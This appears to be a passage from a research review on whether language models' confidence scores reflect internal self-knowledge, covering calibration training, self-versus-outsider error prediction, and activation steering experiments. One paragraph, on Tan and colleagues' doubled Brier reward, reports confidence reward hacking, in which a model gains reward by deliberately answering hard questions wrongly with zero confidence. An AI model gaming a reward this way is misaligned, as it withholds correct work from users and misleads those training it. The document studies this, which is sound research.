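*RL-ARC* repeated RLCR training with other models and test sets. The table compares AUROC before and after training, on questions like those in training and on other datasets. The first four rows are Damani and colleagues' runs, and the last four are *RL-ARC*'s. The averages cover different datasets, so changes within a row matter more than differences between rows.

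| Model and training questions | Similar questions, before | Similar questions, after | Other datasets, before | Other datasets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| OLMo-2-7B, HotpotQA | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B, HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA (repeat) | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
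| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics (repeat) | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics (repeat) | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Llama-8B, mathematics (repeat) | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

In the repeats with mathematics, training hardly improved the ranking on other datasets. Qwen3-8B's ranking score rose from chance to 0.76 on mathematics but by only 0.01 elsewhere. Its ECE there did improve, from 0.34 to 0.22, mostly because training lowered inflated scores in general. If reinforcement learning had taught the model to read a general internal signal of uncertainty, we would expect more of the improvement in ranking to carry over to factual questions. Perhaps no such signal exists, and uncertainty about a calculation looks different inside the model from uncertainty about a name. The separate scorer in *RL-ARC* did even worse, falling from 0.83 on mathematics to 0.57 elsewhere with Qwen3-8B.

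OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B, trained on HotpotQA, did better on the other datasets than on HotpotQA. Right and wrong answers are evidently easier to tell apart in some datasets than in others. A high AUROC on new datasets may just mean that their errors are easy to spot.

Other researchers have found RLCR's scores too high. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that on mathematics problems the scores clustered high and were almost never very low. RLCR had a better ECE than the paper's own method on questions like those in training, but not on unfamiliar ones. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, a 14-billion-parameter model trained with a similar reward kept an average confidence between 0.91 and 0.93 over 437 training steps, while its accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. Supervised training from the same starting point reached an ECE of 0.031, though the paper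 notes that its reinforcement learning runs were only lightly tuned. Wang and colleagues' explanation would fit this case, since reinforcement learning can only reward scores that the model already sometimes produces.

The form of the reward also affects how high the scores are. Tan and colleagues compared rewards that all favour stating the true probability but penalize slight overconfidence and slight underconfidence by different amounts. Models trained with a lighter penalty for overconfidence tended to be more overconfident. Two models with the same information about an answer could therefore state different levels of confidence because their developers chose different rewards.

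Tan and colleagues also doubled the weight of the Brier term. An answer with probability p of being right then receives an average reward of p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 receives 0, so the confidence reward hacking described earlier increases the reward on hard questions. On HotpotQA with paragraphs removed, a 3-billion-parameter model trained this way answered 10% of the hardest questions correctly, compared with 21% for a model rewarded only for correctness. On the easiest questions, the figures were 53% and 63%. The model had learned to detect the questions it was likely to get wrong, but it may have needed only to notice which paragraphs were missing.

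### Changing how the confidence is asked for

An experimenter can also keep the questions and change only the request for a confidence score. Neither the model's knowledge nor the cues in the question change, so a stable estimate based on either should change little.

*Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* tests whether confidence training on one task carries over to another. One version of GPT-4.1-mini learned to state its confidence as a number, and another learned to choose which of two questions it was more likely to get right. Both tasks need an estimate of how likely the model is to answer correctly, but training on either one did not reliably improve the other. Training on both produced broader gains. A model trained on only one task seems to have learned how to respond to that kind of request, rather than an estimate it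 could use for any request. This is some evidence against the view that trained scores report an internal state, and equally against the view that they predict correctness from a question's topic, because either ability should have helped with both tasks.

The study also tested questions on other subjects. On new questions from the training datasets, number training raised AUROC by 0.17 on average and lowered ECE by 0.57. The gains were smaller on questions about medicine, law and common misconceptions. The misconception questions come closest to reversing a cue, because they sound familiar but many people would confidently give the same wrong answer.

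Small changes in a prompt's wording can change the confidence scores a model gives. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) had two models rate the same answers again using equivalent prompts. One prompt asked for the probability that the answer was wrong, which the researchers subtracted from 1. Individual scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed 0.8, a threshold a user might use to decide which answers to check. The study had only 99 questions and at most nine errors per model, so its AUROCs are uncertain, but how much the scores moved doesn't depend on the number of errors.

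Scores computed from an answer's probability also depend on the text in front of the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, changed that text while keeping each answer and its correctness label fixed. Across five models and four datasets, the answer's probability had an average AUROC of 0.57 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.76 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it, which also asked for a confidence score. The verbalized score stayed at 0.70, so it did better than the answer's probability in the first case and worse in the second. On HotpotQA, RLCR scored slightly lower than answer probability, 0.69 to 0.72, and a similar choice of preceding text could plausibly change which one scores higher.

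### What a score follows when familiar cues are gone

If a task is unfamiliar enough, a prompted score may carry almost no information about whether an individual answer is right. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to identify text by the age of its author. Only Claude Fable 5's confidence had a significant positive correlation with correctness, and it was just 0.12. DeepSeek V4's confidence stayed near 88% regardless of the item. Confidence differed more between models than between right and wrong answers.

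Trained scores can do better, and Yax and colleagues have the most informative evidence about what these scores track on unfamiliar topics. They kept whole topics out of their ten models' training, so a forecast based on average accuracy by topic would have no data for the test topics. Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with their accuracy. The trained score, which the researchers read from the model's activations, had a correlation of 0.73.

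As described earlier, the trained scores on distant topics followed the model's consistency more closely than its accuracy. Yax and colleagues define consistency as

consistency = 1 − H / log M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over them, a measure of how spread out they are. If the model spreads its probability evenly, consistency is 0. If it puts everything on one option, consistency is 1, whether or not that option is right. Suppose a model gives 97% to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three. Its consistency is 0.88 and its accuracy is 0.01.

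Cases like this caused the largest errors. When Qwen3.5-9B reliably chose the wrong option on a medical question, its trained score was often high. The score never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing among four options, although the model's accuracy on many questions was lower. On arithmetic, where the held-out topics closely resembled the training topics, the score had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and was low when the model was consistently wrong.

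The order of learning fits this division. Early in training, the scores began to track consistency, and they did so across datasets. They began to track accuracy later, and only on questions close to the training data. The models apparently learned to estimate how consistent their answers were, then added corrections for the kinds of questions on which consistent answers had been wrong. Those corrections predict correctness from cues and don't generalize far beyond the training topics.

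The accuracy that scores keep on distant topics looks more like self-report, because a question's text doesn't show how a model divides its probability among the options. The models gave their scores before answering, so they had no written answer to check, although they could silently weigh the options. But a question's wording also helps predict how widely a model will spread its probability, since obscure names tend to spread it out. Testing whether a different model can predict the scores from the same questions could help show how much they depend on information only the original model has.

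## Whether a model predicts its own errors better than another model can

If a confidence score depends on information that only the model itself has, no other model should be able to match it. Researchers test this by recording one model's behaviour, training both that model (the target) and a second model (the outsider) to predict it, and comparing the two on new cases.

Both models learn from the record which kinds of question the target gets wrong, so this knowledge gives neither an advantage. The outsider is also a much stronger predictor than the small text classifiers in question-only baselines. It is a language model of similar ability, so it can recognize obscure names and hard problems about as well as the target can. If the target still predicts its own errors better, it may have privileged access, meaning information about itself that an observer with the same data lacks.

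### Where the test comes from

Binder, Chua and colleagues introduced this test in *Looking Inward* (2024). They define introspection as acquiring knowledge that comes from a model's internal states and is neither contained in nor derived from its training data. By that definition, a model that has learned from its graded answers that it is bad at three-digit multiplication isn't introspecting.

Binder et al. (2024) trained GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models to predict simple properties of their own replies to hypothetical prompts, such as whether a reply would favour a short-term or a long-term option. Llama predicted these properties of its own replies 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although both had trained on the same record of Llama's replies. One mechanism they suggest is self-simulation, in which the model internally computes what it would reply and then determines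 the property from that reply.

The advantage appeared on simple tasks, but not on more complex ones or on tasks unlike those in training. In replies to comments on *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, a post about the paper, the researchers add that it is easy to run experiments in which models show no advantage at predicting themselves.

Even a large advantage of this kind might not carry over to confidence scores. A model that simulated itself perfectly could predict that it would answer "James Monroe", but the simulation alone would not show that the answer was wrong. To predict correctness, the model also needs some sign of how reliable the answer is.

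*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that a model may predict itself better than it predicts another model without introspecting, because the two differ in training data or built-in tendencies. For instance, a model that tends to answer "blue" when unsure might guess "blue" when predicting any model's reply, including its own. It would then be right more often about itself without consulting its internal state.

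### Llama and Qwen on each other's errors

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, applied the test to correctness. They collected paragraph-length answers to MMLU exam questions, had another model grade them against the answer key, and fine-tuned language models on about 10,000 graded answers from each target model. In one version, the predictor received only the question and the target's name, and learned to reply "yes" or "no" to whether the target would answer correctly. The score is the probability of "yes". Because this score is trained, like P(IK), the study is more relevant here than the many studies of probes or prompted reports.

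For Llama3-70B's answers, the predictor built on Llama was right 77.6% of the time and the one built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B 78.2%. These figures are less informative than they look because Llama answers about 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that always output "yes" would do about as well.

AUROC is a better guide, and Xiao and colleagues report it for several pairs of models. A model's self-advantage is its AUROC on its own answers minus the other model's AUROC on the same answers. The last column of the table averages the two models' self-advantages. If one model is the better predictor overall, its self-advantage rises and the other's falls by about the same amount, so the average mostly removes this effect.

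| First and second model | Answer shown? | First model's answers: self / outsider | Second model's answers: self / outsider | Average self-advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, Llama3-70B | No | 0.763 / 0.732 | 0.747 / 0.753 | +0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B | No | 0.730 / 0.737 | 0.728 / 0.703 | +0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B | No | 0.719 / 0.751 | 0.756 / 0.714 | +0.005 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, Llama3-70B | Yes | 0.838 / 0.784 | 0.788 / 0.875 | −0.017 |
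| Qwen2.5-7B, Llama3.1-8B | Yes | 0.791 / 0.790 | 0.775 / 0.804 | −0.014 |

Without the answer, the average is positive for all three pairs but never above 0.013. The same calculation also gave 0.013 for Kadavath and colleagues' two models. Differences this small could easily be chance. If training on correctness labels does teach a model to read a private signal, that signal adds very little to its predictions on exam questions.

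When the predictor also sees the answer, the average turns negative. Xiao and colleagues explain that Qwen2.5-72B predicts both large models' correctness better because it knows more (it answers 83.5% of the questions correctly). But general strength should mostly cancel out of the average, so something else seems to make a model worse at judging its own answers. A likely cause is that it checks an answer against the same stored facts that produced it. If it has stored the wrong date for a treaty, it will give that date and then score it highly, while another model that has stored the right date can give the answer a low score.

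Untrained predictors weren't consistently better at predicting their own correctness either. Xiao and colleagues had five small models predict whether their own and one another's answers were correct. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor for every model, with AUROCs of 0.82 to 0.84 for the other four and 0.79 for itself. Mistral-7B did better on its own answers than on any other model's, but the other four models also did best on Mistral's answers, which suggests that Mistral's errors were the easiest to spot.

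### One predictor for eight models

Xiao and colleagues then trained a single predictor, built on Qwen3-8B, on the combined records of eight models. They compared it with eight separate predictors, each trained on one model's record, and kept the total amount of training the same. All the predictors saw the answers. The joint predictor was right 82.9% of the time on average and the separate ones 80.7%, and its AUROC was 0.041 higher. It did better for all eight models. For Qwen3-8B itself, the joint predictor had an AUROC of 0.867, while Qwen3-8B trained only on its own record had 0.835.

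Most of what the joint predictor learned applied across models, which fits Kapoor and colleagues' finding that Mistral could learn to score Llama's answers. On answers from Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model absent from its training, the joint predictor had an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record. When the joint predictor was given only the option the target had chosen, leaving out the target's name during training lowered the AUROC by just 0.005.

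The skill transferred less well to another dataset. After training on MMLU, the joint predictor ranked answers to TriviaQA questions as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA did (AUROC 0.90 for both), but its calibration was worse, with an ECE of 0.105 compared with 0.023. Rescaling its scores with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced its ECE to 0.031.

Xiao and colleagues conclude that reliable confidence estimation is a skill that carries over between models and comes from records of past correctness, not from introspection. The evidence that it carries over is good. But the joint predictor's success doesn't count against introspection, because it had eight times as many graded answers to learn from as each separate predictor. The extra training in checking answers would help it whether or not a model has a private signal about its own errors.

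### Why agreement can hide a private signal

Ashuach and colleagues argue that comparisons on ordinary test sets can miss privileged access. They used three models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and trained linear probes to predict whether one model would answer a question correctly. Each probe used either that model's activations or another's, taken at the last token of the question, before any answer.

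On full test sets, a model's own activations did not consistently predict its correctness better than other models' activations did. Gemma's activations predicted Gemma's correctness on factual questions better than other models' activations did. But they were also usually the best outside predictor of the other two models' correctness, which suggests that they are more informative in general.

On average, two of these models were either both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. An outside model's signal about its own correctness can therefore substitute for a signal about the target model's correctness.

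An invented example shows how well one model can predict another's errors when the two tend to get the same questions right. Two models, a target and an outsider, each answer half of the questions correctly, and they are both right or both wrong on 80% of them. Each has a private signal that matches its own correctness 75% of the time, and the text of the question doesn't help predict correctness. The target's signal predicts the target's correctness with an AUROC of 0.75. The outsider's signal matches the target's correctness on 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65% of questions, for an AUROC of 0.65. Chance is 0.5, so the outsider gets 60% of the target's advantage over chance without any access to the target.

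### Testing only where two models disagree

To remove this effect, Ashuach and colleagues tested the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They still trained the probes on all the questions. On those test questions, the outsider is right exactly when the target is wrong, so a probe trained only on such questions could do well without any information about the target, by detecting whether the outsider was right and predicting the opposite.

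On the disagreements, each of the three models' own activations predicted its errors better than the outsiders' activations did, on all three factual datasets. Ashuach and colleagues report a gain of about 5%, which seems to be measured as a share of the gap between the outsider's AUROC and a perfect 1. When they added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, as another possible outsider, the original three models' gains in AUROC itself were 0.015 to 0.034, and two of the nine gains were no longer statistically significant.

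A model's own activations gave no advantage on mathematics. On one set of grade-school problems, other models usually predicted the target's errors better than its own activations did, but each pair of models disagreed on only about 140 to 220 of those problems. The difference from factual questions makes sense because models memorize different facts, whereas any model can detect the structure that makes a math problem hard. The advantage on factual questions was close to zero in early layers and grew from about layer 10 or 15 onward. Ashuach and colleagues consider this consistent with a signal that builds up while the model retrieves the fact, though they note that their evidence is only correlational.

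The private signal appears to be small. Calculated from the gains and percentages, the AUROCs on the factual disagreements were only about 0.50 to 0.57 for the target's own activations and about 0.48 to 0.56 for the best outsiders'. In the invented example, where the whole signal is private, the target's AUROC would stay at 0.75 on the disagreements and the outsider's would fall to 0.25. If the whole signal were public and the models equally accurate, both would be near 0.5, which is much closer to the real results.

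The gains may even overstate what the target's activations contain. On questions where the models disagree, an outsider's information about its own correctness is misleading, so part of each gain could come from the outsider's probe performing worse. Ashuach and colleagues consider whether these questions are harder, and argue that difficulty should hurt all probes equally, whereas the outsiders' performance fell further. This is evidence against difficulty as the explanation, but a misleading signal in the outsider would produce the same pattern.

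Much of the signal is tied to the names in a question. When Ashuach and colleagues replaced each factual question with a list of its names and nouns, the probes kept 54% to 75% of their above-chance performance, depending on the dataset. This result doesn't favour either reading, since a name can be obscure to everyone or unfamiliar to just one model.

### Self-reports about other things

Studies of self-reports that don't concern correctness have had mixed results. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, asked four models from OpenAI and Google to write a sentence and then judge whether their sampling temperature, which controls how randomly each token is chosen, was high or low. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a "factual" one, whatever the real setting.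 Other models that saw only the prompt and the sentence were equally accurate, but neither group did better than chance.

This makes it a weak test of privileged access. Temperature also takes effect only after the model has computed its probabilities, so the activations contain no direct trace of it for the model to report.

Song and colleagues add a useful condition to the test: a self-report should be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. An outsider that samples 30 answers and counts how often they agree might well beat the model's own confidence score, but it would need roughly 30 times as much computation.

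Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, ran the full test by training models to predict whether a specific change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. For example, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the output of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters a and b. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on about 24,000 such cases about themselves and, in separate runs, on the same number about each other. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it.

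Belinda Li and coworkers had found an advantage with the same two models on a narrower question, whether a hint planted in the prompt had changed an answer. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. They suggest that such advantages may be fragile, or that a broad task needs more data because a model has to learn the target's general habits before a private signal can help. Binder and colleagues had raised another difficulty. Training changes the model, so the record describes a slightly different model from the one that makes the predictions. Confidence training on a fixed set of old answers has the same problem.

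*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) did find an advantage for a model's own explanations. In the study, models made yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explained them. Other models then tried to predict what the first model would answer in a similar case. Seeing the model's own explanation removed 30% to 36% of these predictors' errors, depending on the model family. Seeing an explanation from a model in a different family that had given the same answer removed 28% to 33%. The model's own explanation removed more errors in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points.

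Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that part of this advantage may come from written reasoning that only the explaining model had access to. But Gemma 3, which doesn't reason in writing first, still had an advantage of 1.7 points. A more serious objection is that the outside models had no record of the target's behaviour to learn from. When an outside model explains why it gave the same answer as the target, it describes its own reasons, which may differ from the target's. A model's explanations could fit its later answers because both come from the same learned tendencies, even if the model doesn't read any internal state.

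### A reader who sees only the reasoning

When a model reasons in writing before it gives a score, an outsider can read that reasoning. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested how much of the score an outsider can recover from it. They made DeepSeek R1-32B, an open reasoning model, reason for a set number of tokens before stating an answer and a confidence. On 270 questions, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.56 without reasoning and 0.85 after about 3,400 tokens of reasoning.

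They then gave only the reasoning text to GPT-4o-mini, which listed the candidate answers in it and estimated the probability that each was DeepSeek's final answer. The spread of those probabilities served as GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty score. With the longest reasoning, GPT-4o-mini's AUROC was 0.841 and DeepSeek's was 0.851.

Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no directly accessible sense of its uncertainty, and that the score summarizes the alternatives it has written down. Their evidence doesn't support a conclusion this strong. The two sets of scores had a correlation of only 0.57, so they often differed on individual questions even though they ranked errors about equally well. The prompt also told DeepSeek to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned, which put explicit statements of doubt into the text. And doubt in the written reasoning could itself come from an internal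 state.

The poor scores without reasoning came from prompting rather than training, so they don't show that such a state is missing. Li and colleagues, who developed ConfTuner, also found that a model's activations predicted correctness without long reasoning, although public cues may explain part of that result.

### When an outsider does equally well

A target model's score can be a self-report even if another model predicts the target's errors just as well. Suppose the target's score depends only on how firmly it has stored a fact. Another model that learned from much the same web text will have stored most of the same facts about as firmly, so a score based on its own memory will also predict whether the target's answers are correct. The information then isn't exclusive to the target, but a self-report only requires the target's score to vary with the target's own state.

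MMLU is a poor test for exclusive information because it covers textbook knowledge that most models share. In ten of its subjects, the standard deviation of accuracy across Xiao and colleagues' eight models was below 5%. Exclusive information would be easier to detect with questions about obscure people, or about invented events that appear in only one model's training data.

Still, these results limit how much exclusive information trained scores are likely to use on ordinary questions. In the invented example, a wholly private signal produced a gap of 0.10 on the full test set even though the models agreed 80% of the time. The largest average advantage in Xiao and colleagues' data was 0.013. The comparison is rough, but agreement between the models is unlikely to have hidden a large private signal unless their signals also failed on the same questions.

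The two-copy experiment described earlier would avoid this ambiguity because it changes the stored information in only one copy of the model.

### From a probe's advantage to a trained score

Ashuach and colleagues found the factual advantage using probes, and a model's own score may not use the same information. For example, in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) added a vector to the activations for one of nine sentences in a prompt and asked OLMo 3 32B, an open model, which sentence had changed. Early in pretraining, a linear probe picked the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answer was at chance, 11.1%.

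When the researchers added the vector at layer 0 of the finished base model, the probe was 99.1% accurate and the model's own answers were 89.6% accurate. When they added it at layer 6, the model's accuracy was only 37.7%. The probe also did better than chance, at 37.2%, in an untrained network with random weights, so a probe can detect information that a network cannot report.

The experiment didn't test correctness, and the probe, unlike the model, had learned from labelled examples. Confidence training gives the model labelled examples too, so it could in principle teach the model to use what a probe detects. Xiao and colleagues' work on trained scores comes closest to testing whether it does, but they used mostly exam questions and didn't look separately at the questions on which the models disagree.

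An experiment could combine the two designs. Two models would learn from the same records to score their own and each other's correctness before seeing an answer, and would then be tested on factual questions. To avoid cases where the outsider's own signal is misleading, the experimenter could choose questions that about half of a larger group of models answer correctly. These questions would be about equally hard, and whether the outsider knew the answer would reveal little about whether the target did. Xiao and colleagues could run this test on the graded TriviaQA answers they already have from eight models. If each model predicted its own errors better than the outsider did on those questions, its trained score would very likely be using information that the outsider lacks.

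## Steering and swapping activations to see what moves the score

Comparing a model with outsiders can show that its score contains extra information about the model, but not which activations the score depends on. To find out, researchers change activations while the model runs and check whether the score changes. The text stays the same, so any change in the score must come from the altered activations, though it is harder to establish what those activations represent.

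### Five ways to intervene

The most common method is activation steering. The experimenter averages the activations from high-confidence answers, subtracts the average from low-confidence answers, and adds the resulting vector to the activation at a chosen token and layer:

v = mean(h | high confidence) − mean(h | low confidence)

h′ = h + αv

where h is the activation and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes toward low confidence. The other methods replace an activation or cut a connection.

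| Method | What the experimenter does | What a change in the score would show |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Adds a vector to an activation | Something the vector represents affects the score from that point on |
| Patching | Corrupts the input, then restores one activation from an uncorrupted run | The restored activation holds enough information to bring back at least part of the score |
| Ablation | Replaces an activation with zero or an average | The model was using information at that point |
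| Swapping | Inserts the activation from a different question | The activation carries something that sets the score, provided the score moves toward the other question's |
| Attention blocking | Stops the model from using one token's activation when it processes a later token | Information that the score needs travels between those two tokens |

An ablation that changes nothing is hard to interpret, because the model may hold the same information somewhere else.

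### A signal stored just after the answer

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, a team at Google DeepMind applied all five methods to Gemma 3 27B, an open model with 62 layers. Gemma first answered trivia questions. In a new prompt, the researchers showed it each question with its own answer and asked it to choose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without any reasoning. They did not train Gemma to report confidence. Its confidence ratings had an AUROC of 0.71.

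They focused on two tokens: the line break right after the answer, and the colon at the end of the prompt, where Gemma writes its score. A language model processes text from left to right, so the activation at the line break can't depend on the request for a confidence score, which comes later. If Gemma computed its confidence only after that request, steering at the line break should not change the score.

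Steering there moved the score strongly in both directions, with the largest effect at layers 21–25. Steering at the colon worked best at layers 30–35. This order suggests that Gemma computes something like confidence as soon as the answer ends and uses it later to write the score. Steering had no effect at the token after the line break, at an earlier colon in the instructions, or at the first token of the answer.

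For the patching test, the researchers replaced the input for every answer token with an average, and Gemma's confidence fell to the lowest class. Restoring the activation at the line break in layer 25 brought back 24.3% of the lost confidence, while restoring the next token's activation brought back none (−1.4%). Restoring the colon's activation in late layers brought back nearly all of it, which was inevitable because the model computes the score directly from that activation. Ablating the line break or the colon partly disrupted the scores, but ablating the token after the line break did not.

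The swapping test checks whether the line break stores confidence in the answer or the answer's content. The researchers took the line-break activation from one question and inserted it while Gemma was scoring another. An activation from a low-confidence question lowered the score of a high-confidence one, and the reverse swap raised it. As a control, they also swapped activations between questions with similar confidence, to measure the disruption caused by inserting any activation from another question. Swaps between high- and low-confidence questions shifted the score by more than this disruption, and the effect peaked at layer 26. The researchers also matched the paired questions and answers by length, so length can't explain the result.

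Blocking attention between tokens suggests that information passes from the answer to the line break and then to the colon. With a short prompt asking for a digit from 0 to 9, blocking the colon's attention to the question and answer changed about 10% of the scores, no more than a control did. Blocking its attention to the line break changed 21%. Blocking the line break's attention to the answer changed about 20%, and the effect occurred at earlier layers.

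This is only part of how Gemma arrives at a score. In the full prompt, more than a hundred tokens separate the line break from the colon, and blocking the direct link between the two had no effect. When the researchers stopped all later tokens from using the answer, 70% of the scores changed. When they let only the line break use it, 40% still changed. The paper calls the stored signal the dominant pathway but not the only one. "Dominant" seems strong for the full prompt, since 40% of the scores changed with that pathway intact.

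The researchers also checked whether their interventions had pushed the activations outside their normal range. Their figures suggest that this did not happen at the lower steering strength. At the higher strength, the steered activations had a cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way) of 0.992 to 0.995 with the originals, below the range of about 0.997 to 1 that covers 90% of natural pairs. But steering shifted the activation at the token after the line break just as far and had no effect there, so general damage to the activations is unlikely to explain the steering effect.

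Similar results appeared with numerical scores, with mathematics and exam questions, and with Qwen2.5-7B, although steering worked less well on Qwen. Magistral Small, a reasoning model, was a partial exception. Patching and swapping worked, but ablating the line break had no effect, probably because the last part of the written reasoning contained the same information.

### What the stored signal contains

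The stored signal contains information beyond a summary of token probabilities. Six measures of the answer's log-probability, including the average and minimum, together explained 10% of the variance in Gemma's verbalized confidence. Activations at the line break explained a further 38%.

That further information didn't make the score more accurate than the answer's average log-probability, which separated right from wrong answers slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71 for the verbalized score. Some of the 38% may come from things that affect the score but have little to do with whether the answer is right.

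The results are evidence against a forecast made from the question alone, at least for this prompted score. Gemma has read the whole question by the last token before its answer, so any forecast based on topic or difficulty should already be available there. But activations at that token explained only about 20% of the variance in confidence, compared with about 75% at the line break in the same analysis, and steering, patching and ablation there had no effect on the score. Confidence also collapsed when the researchers corrupted the answer, which shows that the score depends on the answer.

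Answer checking would produce the same results. Gemma's answers came from an earlier run with the instructions in a different order, and Gemma then read them as part of a new prompt. The activation at the line break is what Gemma computes when it reads that text, and it would be identical if someone else had supplied the same answer under the same label. The researchers conclude that the score reflects an evaluation of how well the question and answer fit, separate from the process that generated the answer. This is close to answer checking, except that Gemma does it before anyone asks it to. The experiment does not show that the signal reflects Gemma's state when it originally produced the answer.

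### Steering a model toward answering or abstaining

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) examines what models do with their confidence. The four-phase study used 1,000 SimpleQA questions, converted to multiple choice with four options.

In Phase 1, models had to choose an answer. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option, rescaled to match accuracy, and separately asked the models to state a confidence score. In Phase 2, they added a fifth option, to abstain, and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its Phase 1 confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as question difficulty, the availability of relevant Wikipedia text or the question's embedding did. But abstaining raised its accuracy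 on the remaining questions only from 63.7% to 69.1%.

Phase 3 tested whether confidence affects abstention by steering Gemma 3 27B's activations at the last token before its answer. Gemma abstained on 28% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence. In Phase 4, the prompt told the models to abstain if their confidence was below a given threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. The models abstained more at higher thresholds, but their Phase 1 confidence still predicted which questions they would answer. The model's own confidence had 1.8 times as much weight as the stated threshold in GPT-4o's decisions and 0.66 times as much in Gemma's.

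Kumaran and colleagues estimate that 67% of the steering effect came from a shift in confidence and 26% from a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. The 67% is less informative than it looks because they measured confidence as the gap between the best answer's probability and the abstention option's probability. Gemma abstains when the abstention option has the highest probability, so that gap nearly determines the outcome. They also built the steering vector by comparing questions where the gap was large with questions where it was small. The experiment shows that they found a direction that controls abstention, but it is less certain whether that direction represents confidence in a more general sense.

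The internal confidence signal that Gemma acted on was only weakly linked to correctness. A probe on the activations just before the answer explained 58% of the variance in Gemma's log-probability confidence and 39% of the variance in its verbalized confidence, but a similar probe for correctness reached an AUROC of only 0.59. After accounting for the two confidence measures, the correctness probe did not help predict abstention (AUROC 0.51). Steering also changed Gemma's accuracy much less than it changed how often Gemma answered. Accuracy on answered questions was 59.2% when the low-confidence push cut the share answered to 33.5%, and 53.7% when the opposite push raised that share to 93%.

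One control does favour an internal source. Activations at the end of the question, before Gemma had seen the options, explained none of the variance in either kind of confidence, even though Gemma could already have predicted its chance of being correct from the topic. But much of a multiple-choice question's difficulty depends on how tempting the wrong options are, and any reader can see those, so the control doesn't rule out a prediction based on the question and options together.

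All of these models had learned to answer questions, not to predict correctness labels. Kumaran and colleagues point out that a model trained to abstain may either use an internal confidence signal or only match patterns that correlated with the training labels.

### Removing parts of the model

Steering pushes a model toward high or low confidence. Ablation can instead damage the model's ability to recall a fact, so the experimenter can check whether its confidence falls too. *SCIURus* (Teplica, Liu and colleagues, 2025) did this with eight open models of 2 to 13 billion parameters. It measured confidence with a P(IK) probe, which used the final layer's activations at the end of the question to predict how many of 32 sampled answers would be right.

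They began with a form of patching. For questions such as "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?", they zeroed the input for the name, then restored activations at one place at a time. They predicted that if a restoration brought the probability of the correct answer halfway back to its original value, the probe's confidence would also return halfway. For most questions, this rule explained more than 60% of the variance.

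They then removed one attention or feed-forward layer at a time across five sets of questions. In general, the removals that hurt accuracy most also changed the probe's confidence most. This relationship was better than chance in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, though the median share of variance explained was only 33%. In 27 of the 38, the probe's average confidence after a removal tracked the altered model's accuracy better than chance.

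Teplica and colleagues conclude that models produce answers and information about uncertainty in largely the same parts of the network. The last result is the most relevant here because the questions stayed the same while the model's ability to answer them changed, and the probe's confidence partly tracked that change.

However, the damage also affects public cues. A model that can't process the name "Abdullah Ahmad Badawi" can neither recall the man's religion nor detect how famous he is, so a probe that relied entirely on fame would also lose confidence as accuracy fell. But when one question asked who owns Google Street View, restoring the token "Google" made the probe more confident and the correct answer, also "Google", less likely. The patching analysis also excluded questions where the model gave the correct answer a probability of 5% or less. When the model was confidently wrong on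 those questions, a probe that tracked how firmly the model held its answer would score high, while a probe that had learned which questions the model gets wrong would score low.

The confidence was also the probe's, not a score that the models wrote.

### Does moving the score show that it reports knowledge?

These experiments establish that changing an activation changes a prompted confidence score. The argument for the self-report reading also assumes that the activation represents how well the model knows the answer, and that a trained score would depend on this knowledge as a prompted score does. The experiments don't establish either assumption.

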